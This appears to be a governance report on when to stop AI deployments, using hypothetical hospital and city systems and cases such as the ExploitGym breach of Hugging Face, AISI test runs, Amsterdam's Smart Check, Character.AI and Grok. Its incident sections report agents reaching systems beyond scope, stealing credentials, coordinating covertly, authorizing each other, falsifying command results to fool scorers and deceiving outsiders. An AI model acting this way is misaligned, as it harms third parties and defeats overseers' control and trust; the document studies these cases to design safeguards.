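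OpenAI considers the search for ready-made solutions a main reason for the attack. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A stop trigger need not depend on which explanation is right, because Hugging Face was outside the agents' scope either way. Some agents recognized this, including one that described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and continued anyway.

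The triggers in the table above would have applied well before the breach. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What had happened | Trigger | OpenAI's response | Days until the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | During training, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Covert coordination, access outside the task | The leaders who later handled the July alerts did not know how significant this was | 46 |
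| 27 June | After a security alert, responders found ExploitGym agents using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems | The same two | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | 14 |
| 5 July | Responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of that service | Acquisition of resources | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July | 6 |
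| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Covert coordination, access outside the task | No detection until 19 July | 3 |
| 10 July | An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and shared them | Acquisition of resources | No detection until 19 July | 1 |

The May sightings came from training runs, so a stop then would have interrupted training rather than the July test. That might have done more good than stopping the test, because OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour that later led to the attack.

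The alert of 27 June was the clearest missed chance to trigger a stop. Responders had already connected the activity to the agents two weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. But agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so staff on call cannot tell from an alert about suspicious network activity whether an agent is doing its task or is out of control unless somebody has written down which systems it may attack.

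A scope also has to specify who can widen it. During the attack, one agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took that as authorization. The hospital should let only a named person extend the coding agent's scope, through a channel that no agent can write to.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors with hindsight. The evidence for the earliest warnings also comes only from OpenAI. The three outside investigators spent six days on its premises and mostly studied events from 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's response.

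### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a smaller incident later that month. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. About 8% of the runs included an unsanctioned action, but that average is a poor guide to any of the seven models because one model took most of the actions.

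AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and disabled the filters against misuse, so they did not break out of anything. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers and left behind accounts that later agents found and used.

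A trigger for deceiving operators would not have fired on the invented people, since the agent was deceiving an outsider. A rule on scope would have covered them if it forbade contact with anyone outside the institute. The accounts that passed from one agent to another were covert coordination. Both kinds of conduct were detectable in principle as soon as the agent opened its first false account or posted its first message. Business Standard reports that AISI's first alert came on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers, so some of the conduct may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

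Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* gives two reasons why nobody stepped in earlier. AISI had not built its monitoring to watch the runs live, and it had not specifically told the agents to avoid the open internet or social engineering (manipulating people into helping). A live observer would therefore have had to guess whether writing to a maintainer was allowed.

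The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of further incidents that METR has documented across all the major AI companies, but their rate can't be calculated without the number of runs.

Both incidents suggest an earlier and milder trigger, a lack of progress. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. AISI also suspects that a nearly impossible task pushed its agents towards unusual methods. An agent that makes no progress should have to stop and report before it looks for another way in. The hospital could set the limit for its coding agent at an hour without progress or five failed attempts.

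### When people lose control

The hospital could write four loss-of-control triggers for the coding agent:

- **Monitoring is down.** The monitoring software sends a signal every minute. If two in a row fail to arrive, the agent may not start any new work.
- **Logs are missing.** The agent numbers its log entries, and the database keeps its own record. If a number is missing or the two records disagree, the agent stops until someone has explained the gap.
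- **A stop command fails.** The agent is still acting two minutes after an employee has told it to halt.
- **Nobody can say what the system is doing.** The person on duty has 15 minutes to state which task the agent is working on, who ordered it and what it has changed. If that person cannot, the agent stops.

These triggers work like the nuclear plant's operating conditions, and they would have applied earlier than any conduct trigger in both the July ExploitGym test and the AISI runs. OpenAI used software to monitor the reasoning of many of its models, but not in the evaluations that led to the attack. AISI had no live monitoring. A rule that no test may run without monitoring would have kept both from starting, and nobody would have needed to recognize an attack in progress. Monitoring takes extra computing power, but a monitor can watch a test without blocking the agent, so the test can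 still measure everything the model can do.

Monitoring is only reliable if the records it uses are accurate. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had successfully falsified some results of their own commands, always on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they were mostly trying to mislead the automated scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but on 19 July its agents obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool. A deployer should treat such access as a loss of monitoring, even if the screens look normal, and should keep a second log that the agent cannot reach.

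### From the termination principle to a shutdown drill

The idea that losing control of a system creates a duty to stop it is older than today's agents. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a list of twelve rights, duties and prohibitions, ends with a "Termination Obligation", which requires an institution that has established an AI system to terminate it "if human control of the system is no longer possible". In the explanatory notes, The Public Voice calls this the "ultimate statement of accountability".

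The obligation is flawed as a stop trigger because it takes effect only after control is lost, when the institution may be unable to terminate the system. The version among the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign's examples of possible red lines would apply earlier. It would forbid developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing control, so someone would have to establish beforehand whether termination works.

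A deployer can make this checkable by replacing the general terms with specific ones. "Human control" can mean that the employee on duty is able to stop the agent, "immediately" can mean within a set number of minutes, and "no longer possible" can mean that a drill has failed. The drill is needed because an organization that has not recently stopped its system does not know whether it can. Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor*, an opinion piece by a member of a commission on AI red lines, also distinguishes committing to human oversight from demonstrating that people can interrupt a system.

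The hospital could run the drill every three months, without warning, while the coding agent is working on a copy of the records. Whoever is on night duty should give the order, not the engineer who built the system.

1. Within two minutes, the agent issues no new commands.
2. Within ten minutes, its passwords no longer work, and any helper agents and scheduled jobs it started have stopped.
3. For the next hour, the network's own logs show no activity from it.
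4. The staff repeat the exercise by a second route that the agent cannot influence, such as cutting its network connection.

If any step fails, the hospital suspends the deployment that day. The hospital may restart the agent after someone has fixed the fault and the drill has succeeded twice.

A successful drill does not guarantee that the agent will stop when it matters, because a model that can recognize a test might obey during the drill and resist later, just as it might underperform in a test of its capabilities. The drill also covers only the copies that the staff know about. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The hospital has far fewer systems to search, but it should still begin each drill by listing every place where the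 agent runs.

### Automatic stops and human review

The World Economic Forum council suggests automated shutdown when monitoring detects that an AI system has crossed a red line. The main argument for this is that agents can act faster than people can respond. More than 50 agents joined the July message board within hours of its first message. On 11 July, the agents first stole data from Hugging Face's servers and, less than twelve hours later, ran their first command on one of them. If the hospital's agent misbehaves at midnight, a review at nine the next morning will probably come too late.

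People are better at telling a real breach from an outdated list, but they can also talk themselves out of stopping, as the decision of 27 June shows. One compromise is to stop the system by default once a deadline passes. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Applied on 27 June, this rule should have led to a pause, because the alert was real. But the responders might still have closed the alert as harmless by arguing that the test was meant to involve hacking, so a deadline does not help unless someone has defined the test's scope.

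False alarms are the main argument against automatic stops. If the agent halts every night because someone has renamed a folder, the staff will switch the trigger off. How often this would happen depends on the threshold and on how rare real breaches are. A false alarm also does more harm in some deployments than in others. OpenAI and AISI were running tests, where an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time and delays a result, so they could set more sensitive automatic triggers than a hospital that needs its records by morning.

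Stopping can do harm. If the coding agent halts after moving 120,000 of 200,000 patient records, a doctor may look for an allergy in the wrong database. The hospital can reduce this risk by having the agent move records in batches of 500, each of which either finishes or leaves the old records untouched. After a minor signal, the agent finishes its current batch and then stops. If the signal is serious, the software cuts the agent's access immediately, and staff repair the damage from a backup.

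| Signal | What happens automatically | What a person then decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring is silent for two minutes | The agent finishes its batch and pauses | When monitoring is reliable enough to resume |
| The agent tries to log in to an unlisted system | Software blocks the attempt and freezes the agent | Within 30 minutes, whether the list was out of date; otherwise the agent stays off |
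| The agent uses a password that nobody issued to it | Software cuts all its access, even in the middle of a batch | Which other systems to check, and what to restore |
| The agent's report contradicts the database | The agent finishes its batch and pauses | Whether the error affects earlier batches |
| The stop command fails | The second route cuts the network connection | Nothing until the cause is known and the drill has succeeded twice |

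The freeze in the second row should have a time limit, because a frozen transfer can lock records that the emergency department needs. After 30 minutes without a decision, the software should reverse the unfinished batch and release the records, but the agent should stay off.

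## Which harms to people can trigger a stop?

Suppose the hospital's coding agent moves all 200,000 patient records without leaving its authorized scope, and every log is in order. A week later, a nurse finds that the new database displays only the first allergy on each patient's list. One patient has already had a severe reaction to the second allergen on his list. No trigger based on the agent's conduct would have caught this. The hospital also needs triggers based on what happens to people, which apply even if nobody yet knows what went wrong in the system.

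Such a trigger should apply to credible reports of harm as well as confirmed harm, because confirmation can take months. The hospital could call a report credible if it identifies a person, describes a specific injury or loss, and matches something in the hospital's records. A ward doctor's incident form would meet this test, but someone should still read reports that don't, such as an angry post that names nobody.

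| Harm | Evidence that should be enough to stop | Why it may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | A doctor links an injury to something the system did or left out | Staff blame a colleague's mistake |
| Sexual exploitation | One confirmed sexual image of a child, or of an identifiable adult who did not consent | The victim may not know the image exists |
| Discrimination | The system wrongs one group more often than another, by a margin fixed beforehand | Nobody can see it from a single case |
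| Wrongful loss of rights or benefits | A reviewer finds that someone lost a benefit through an error the system will repeat | People assume the decision was right and do not appeal |

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal combined the last two. The authorities used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The algorithm flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, and Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found no meaningful human oversight of how it adapted over time. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes or broke up, harm that repaying the benefits years later cannot fully undo.

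### Combining severity, numbers and reversibility

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight main questions, asked in order, for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it is crossing borders and whether anyone can reverse it. An organization deciding whether to stop one system can drop the questions about borders and adapt most of the others.

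A hypothetical city uses AI to check housing benefit claims and suspend payments that look wrong. It can rate the severity of harms on the five-level scale that Gomez and colleagues use, which runs from negligible to catastrophic. They escalate at level 4, "severe". The city should stop its system at lower levels too, because it is only switching off its own software.

Gomez and colleagues divide reversibility into four layers: whether someone can halt the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and restore society to its earlier condition. In the city's case, the last layer concerns the condition of the household. Even if the city has switched off the software, corrected the file and repaid the money, the family may still have lost its flat.

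The share of the harm that nobody can undo is a number *D* between 0 and 1. The overall damage is then

*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

where *C* is the cost per person or household affected, *N* is how many there are, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of getting back to a workable state. Suppose 400 households each miss €900 and the city repays them within a fortnight, so that *D* is only 0.02. Leaving *C*ᵣ aside, the lasting damage is €7,200. If five households are evicted at a cost of €20,000 each and *D* is 0.8, it is €80,000. Five evictions outweigh 400 late payments.

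Nobody knows *D* on the first day, so for the initial decision Gomez and colleagues use the highest value that fits the first reports instead of the full formula, and revise it later. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where keeping the chance to act differently later has value in itself when damage may be permanent and its extent is uncertain. Pausing the software preserves that chance, since the city can restart it on Friday but cannot undo an eviction. This argument works only if the pause is harmless, so the city must keep paying benefits while the software is off.

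The city could combine the three factors like this, with its own numbers in place of these invented ones:

| Harm to each household | The city can undo it fully | The city cannot undo it, or does not know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a threatening letter sent in error | Suspend after 50 cases | Suspend after 10 |
| Substantial, such as a month without benefit | Suspend after 5 | Suspend after 1 |
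| Severe, such as a serious injury | Suspend after 1 | Suspend after 1, and have an outsider decide on the restart |

A household that has missed a month's benefit starts in the right-hand column. It moves to the left-hand column once the city has paid the missed benefit and the landlord confirms that no eviction is under way.

The counts cover cases that share a cause and occur within a set period. Gomez and colleagues suggest about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for similar deployments, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. They think a single provider can reliably spot only the first kind of pattern. Thirty days would be too short for the city, because a tenant may not appeal until the second payment fails to arrive. The city should group cases by the date of the decision rather than the date of the complaint, or use a longer period,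 such as the six months over which EU rules for banks group related computer failures.

The city should also suspend the software before anyone has proved that it caused the harm, and then check whether a clerk made the mistake. This follows the international criteria, under which a case with an unclear cause stays in the process while somebody investigates.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or age. Applicants wrongly flagged for investigation did not directly lose the benefit, but investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and payments may arrive late during the investigation.

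The first warning came in March 2022, when the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, asked the city to discontinue the experiment. The council argued that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In May, the city's own analysts tested the model on recent applications and found strong bias against migrants.

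The strength depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and summary data from the city and calculated four common fairness measures for that first version.

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
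| Among those with nothing to investigate, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Among those it flags, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The same model is therefore biased against non-Dutch applicants by three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth. If the groups really differ in how many applications deserve investigation, no adjustment can equalize all of these measures at once. A rule to "stop if the system discriminates" can't be applied until someone picks a measure. Amsterdam picked the second to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

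The analysts then changed how much each past case counted in training, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. The city went ahead with a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, and bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to send fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

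In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. Project staff had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but Pulitzer Center quotes the project manager as saying the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants.

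The decision came 20 months after the council's letter and 18 months after the first biased test, apparently when live use had already ended. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, in the official Algorithm Register, dates it from April to July and gives September as the end date. On either account, nobody stopped the pilot before the city had scored all the applicants in it. Groot Wassink did prevent a second round, which was worthwhile.

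The team had known that the project would end if it could not correct the bias, which is close to a stop trigger. But the published accounts give no figure for how much bias was too much. The decision to stop was easy at 22%, but at 8% the people who wanted another year might well have got it.

Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair either. Applications went back to caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a bit like no decision". The city could not say whether the live model was worse than the caseworkers, because the model had entirely replaced their screening during the pilot. If caseworkers had screened a random fifth of the applications as before, the city could have compared the two and had a better basis for deciding which process to stop.

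### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of intimate conversations with one of them, and in October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Other families also sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who died in November 2023. The company introduced a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents, but still allowed teenagers to use open-ended chat.

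On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. It cited regulators' questions and news reports about how such chats affect teenagers. The cut-off came almost 21 months after the boy's death and 13 months after his mother's lawsuit. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury will decide whether the chats caused these deaths.

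Proof that the AI caused the harm is a poor basis for a trigger. When Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to psychological harm from chatbots, they found it practically impossible to say whether an individual would have come to harm without the AI. A company that waits for such proof may never stop. But some of a popular app's teenage users will attempt suicide whatever the app does, so a company that stops after any user's death would have to stop repeatedly.

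The content of the conversations is more useful. Participants at the Athens Roundtable discussed a red line that would forbid AI systems from guiding, encouraging or reinforcing ideas of self-harm, particularly with minors. A trained reviewer can read a teenager's last weeks of chat and judge whether a character did this. If it did, the company would suspend open-ended chat for minors until tests showed that its characters no longer did. Character.AI could have applied such a rule within days of receiving Garcia's lawsuit, without taking a position on why her son died.

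The company eventually chose a sensibly narrow stop. Adults kept the service, and teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos with characters. But this kind of stop depends on the company knowing its users' ages, since a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 keeps the chat. The report by The Future Society also records a warning that over-broad restrictions could violate children's rights to expression and association. That is a good reason to specify which function stops, here open-ended chat, rather than bar minors from the whole product.

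### Grok's image editing

xAI acted much faster over Grok, its chatbot, probably because the harm was in public view. In late December 2025 X, the social network owned by xAI, gave users a button for editing posted pictures with Grok. Thousands of them used Grok to create sexualized images of people who had not consented, including children, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour.

On 9 January 2026, X restricted image editing through Grok to paying subscribers, although other people could still use Grok's separate app. On 14 January, about three weeks after the button appeared, X announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing, for subscribers too. The paywall only restricted who could cause the harm, while the second measure targeted the harm itself. A day at the peak rate would produce about 160,000 images, so each day between the two measures mattered.

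xAI could have seen this coming. In August 2025 it had released a video generator with a "spicy" setting, and reporters soon obtained nude clips of celebrities from it. Anyone testing the new button with a few photographs of clothed volunteers would probably have found the problem before launch.

The case exposes a weakness in severity scales. Judged alone, each image might score only 2 or 3 out of 5. Gomez and colleagues are inconsistent about the images' combined severity. One passage says that together they pass the severity threshold, but another says that they never reach level 4 in any category and that the incident escalates only because the harm crossed borders; regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. If the second account is right, an organization that has dropped the questions about borders must rely on a scale that does not rate thousands of sexual images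 as severe.

The images of children also scored no higher on the scale than those of adults. Gomez and colleagues recommend raising the severity when victims belong to a vulnerable group. For sexual exploitation, it is simpler not to use the scale, as in the first table above, and to switch off the image feature after one confirmed image. Ordinary conversation with the chatbot can continue.

### When the law requires a stop

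Few laws oblige an organization to stop using a particular AI system, and the EU has postponed its most general duties.

| Rule | Who must act | What sets off the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reason to consider that the system does not comply with the Act | Delayed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
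| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Delayed to the same dates |
| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | The system or its use falls under the ban | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| OMB M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office | US federal agencies | A high-impact use of AI does not meet the minimum safeguards | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |

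Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate", so a quick repair may be enough. Article 26(5) is stricter and does set a stop trigger. A deployer with reason to think that the system poses such a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use, even if no one has been hurt yet.

It would have suited Amsterdam, since the Act classes AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. But the Digital Omnibus moved the start date for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, the AI Act does not oblige a European city that finds bias in its welfare software to suspend that software, though the city must still comply with discrimination and data protection law. The city can already adopt the wording of Article 26(5) as its own rule.

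The ban on intimate imagery is a red line like the others in Article 5, so it applies regardless of the number of victims. A provider whose image tool falls under the ban cannot keep it running by showing that few people misuse it.

The American memorandum requires a stop when safeguards are missing, rather than when harm occurs. It calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal, among other things. If the agency cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the system. An auditor can check most of the requirements from documents, before any claimant has lost a benefit. However, the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if complying would seriously impede critical operations.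 An agency could also meet every requirement and still run a system that harms people.

Laws on reporting incidents are a poor substitute for these duties, because an organization that used its reporting duties as stop triggers would stop far too late. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For several kinds of lesser incident, a developer has to report only after a death or an injury, and Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer may never learn of the injury.

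### Acting before someone is hurt

Even a well-written harm trigger usually takes effect only after someone has suffered, which is an obvious flaw. A rule that stops a chatbot after one death, for example, may prevent a second death but comes too late to prevent the first. However, all three companies and authorities above had earlier signals, each of which could have led to a milder step than a full stop.

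| Deployment | Earlier signal | Time before the stop | What the signal could have triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Biased test results in May 2022 | 18 months | A fixed limit on bias, and a check partway through the pilot |
| Character.AI | Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024 | 13 months | A review of minors' chats, with open-ended chat suspended if it found encouragement of self-harm |
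| Grok | Nude celebrity videos in August 2025 | 5 months | No release of image editing until it had passed tests with photographs of real people |

The lawsuit is the weakest of these, because by then a child had died. Near misses are better, and Gomez and colleagues include one among their ten test cases. In early 2026, security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. It contained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Because the researchers reported the flaw, little harm resulted and the case barely registered on the severity scale. It still produced an alert because of a separate question about near misses.

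Gomez and colleagues leave open whether harm prevented by a planned check should be treated differently from harm avoided by luck. The distinction matters for an organization's trigger. If a hospital pharmacist catches a dangerous dose that an AI system recommended, and checking doses is her job, the safeguard worked and the hospital can log the case and count it towards a pattern. If a visiting relative notices the dose by chance, the hospital should act as if the patient had taken it, because nothing in its procedures would have protected the next patient.

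Complaints come earlier than confirmed harm but are harder to interpret. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected two months before anyone had measured bias. It mainly argued that the city should not run such an experiment on citizens at all, which no test result could have resolved. An organization should have to reply to this kind of objection in writing before launch. Complaints about individual decisions can count towards a threshold, but a low number is weak evidence that a system is harmless, because many people who lose a benefit never complain.

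An early signal also does not help if the next step requires too much certainty. Before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but had not alerted the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Gomez and colleagues exclude the shooting from their escalation process because the AI did not cause it. The shooting is still a useful warning for anyone designing triggers, although it is easy in hindsight to pick out the one account that mattered from all those a company closes.

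Some harms have no distinct first case that could trigger a stop. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 560,000 people by Gomez and colleagues' count, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company that suspended its chatbot whenever such a user appeared could never run it. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the usual rate and acting when it rises, as banks do with fraud, which they expect every day. This would catch a new model that makes things worse, but not one that has been harmful from the beginning, because the harm is already part of the usual rate. For now, each developer also decides for itself what rate is usual. A developer can reduce this problem by measuring the rate in a small trial before general release and having clinicians, not the product team, decide whether it is low enough to use as the baseline.

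## How is the threshold set, and how often will it be wrong?

Once clinicians have decided what rate of harm is low enough for a chatbot, the developer still has to choose what to measure and what value should trigger a stop. That threshold will sometimes be too strict and stop harmless systems until staff disable the trigger, or too lax and fail to stop a system whose rate of harm is too high. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how often to expect each mistake.

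### From a tolerated risk to a threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes the risk a developer accepts from what its testers measure. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In US aviation, for example, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold limits what a model can do. A compute threshold limits the computing power used to train it, which is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of harm. The paper recommends setting the risk threshold first, using it to help choose the capability threshold, and relying mainly on the capability threshold when deciding about a particular model.

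To turn a risk limit into a capability threshold, the developer needs a risk model, which maps the steps from a capability to a harm. In an invented example, a developer tolerates a 1% chance per year that its AI model enables criminals to shut down a hospital. It estimates that 50 groups would try, that none of them could break into a hospital's network today, and that 2% of intruders would stay unnoticed long enough to do the damage. If the AI model gives each group a probability *p* of breaking in, the yearly risk is about 50 × *p* × 0.02, which equals *p*. The developer should therefore stop if *p* exceeds 1%. Testers can estimate *p* by giving novices the AI model and a replica of a hospital network.

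The threshold depends heavily on the guesses. If 500 groups would try, it falls to 0.1%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, describes further problems. Most current risk models treat the steps as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If the developer's model raises the share of unnoticed intruders from 2% to 10%, a threshold of 1% allows a risk of 5%. Including such links quickly becomes laborious, since a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs to consider and one with ten has 45.

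No one can check these risk models against the record either, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. The models also cover only scenarios that somebody thought of. The developer in the example counted groups that attack over the network but forgot those that bribe an employee. Jackson and colleagues warn that many estimates may therefore be lower bounds, but anyone setting a threshold needs an upper bound.

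For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding one could oblige the developer to notify its board or run more tests. They still want companies to write the threshold down beforehand, because a company that already has a finished model has strong reasons to call its risk acceptable. The company can still stay under a fixed threshold by producing a low risk estimate. One remedy is to have a different person estimate each step. In the example, the person who estimates how many groups would try would not also estimate how many go unnoticed.

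Few developers seem to have taken the first step. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, without stating a likelihood and severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because its framework never defines the "severe harm" the developer will not tolerate. Outsiders cannot judge whether such a developer's capability thresholds are strict enough, because they have no stated risk to compare them with.

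Copying a number from another industry is common, but the existing numbers vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Regulators also differ on whether a large accident is worse than several small ones with the same total deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit, for example, becomes 100 times stricter when deaths rise tenfold.

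The threshold also depends on how many scenarios it covers. The US regulator of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, but replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A developer that allows a 1% risk for each of ten independent scenarios accepts a total risk of almost 10%, probably without meaning to.

### What experts agree on

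In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed 166 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* reports how strongly the experts agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey defined a "red line" as a model capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. This definition excludes red lines on uses and behaviour.

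| Type of threshold | Should it exist? | What it should be used for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.28 | Picking out systems for closer scrutiny (0.68) |
| Capability | 1.13 | Deciding when to add safeguards (1.21), when to shut a system down (0.71) |
| Red line | 1.01 | Deciding when to shut a system down (1.07) |
| Risk | 1.07 | Informing the decision to deploy (1.22) |

The experts agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if its system crosses a red line (average 1.27). But their average was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable risk estimates. That is a good reason for caution about strict rules for catastrophic risks, but it does not apply to the hospital's log of passwords or the bank's recordings. Staff can check what happened in such cases,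 so a deployer can set strict rules for them now.

Survey respondents agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and least that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). Most developers still set their own thresholds, including those that have signed the EU's Code of Practice. The survey is weaker evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea, because Schuett and colleagues did not ask that directly and acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

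### Room for error and for time

A threshold should be set below the intolerable level, partly because measurements are inexact and partly because a system can become more dangerous between checks.

In the planning exercise with biology students, the model raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, from 10 to 25 students in 100, which is below the limit of 20 points. Raman and colleagues suggest checking whether the upper end of the confidence interval, and not only the average, lies below the threshold. Here the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 25 points, so the developer cannot rule out an intolerable increase. Raman and colleagues would then test more people. If the developer tested 1,000 students in each group and found the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 12 to 18 points.

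The increase can grow over time even if the model never changes, because users find better prompts and connect new tools. Suppose it grows by as much as 2 points a month and the developer repeats the exercise every three months. The increase could then grow by 6 points between exercises, so the developer should subtract 6 from the limit of 20, along with about 3 for measurement error, and set the threshold at 11. The model with a measured increase of 15 points then fails, although its true effect today is very probably below 20.

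A developer that finds this too strict can get a higher threshold by testing more often. With monthly tests, it subtracts only 2 points for growth, so the threshold rises to 15. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the files that anyone can use to run and retrain it, does not have this option, because it cannot take the model back if it later finds that the model is too dangerous. For such models, Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert.

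Fixed dates are not enough either. Respondents in the Oxford survey supported checks both at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a new version appears (1.30). Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also wanted risk models updated after important events, such as a new kind of attack or evidence that an assumption was wrong. An organization still needs regular checks, because they can show gradual changes that no single event would reveal.

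### How sure does anyone have to be?

Suppose the employee on duty suspects that the hospital's coding agent has crossed a red line but is far from certain. A needless stop costs *C*, and a crossing that nobody stops costs *H*. The probability that a crossing is under way is *p*. If a stop prevents the harm completely, the hospital faces these costs:

| | A crossing is under way | No crossing |
|---|---|---|
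| Stop the agent | 0 | *C* |
| Let it run | *H* | 0 |

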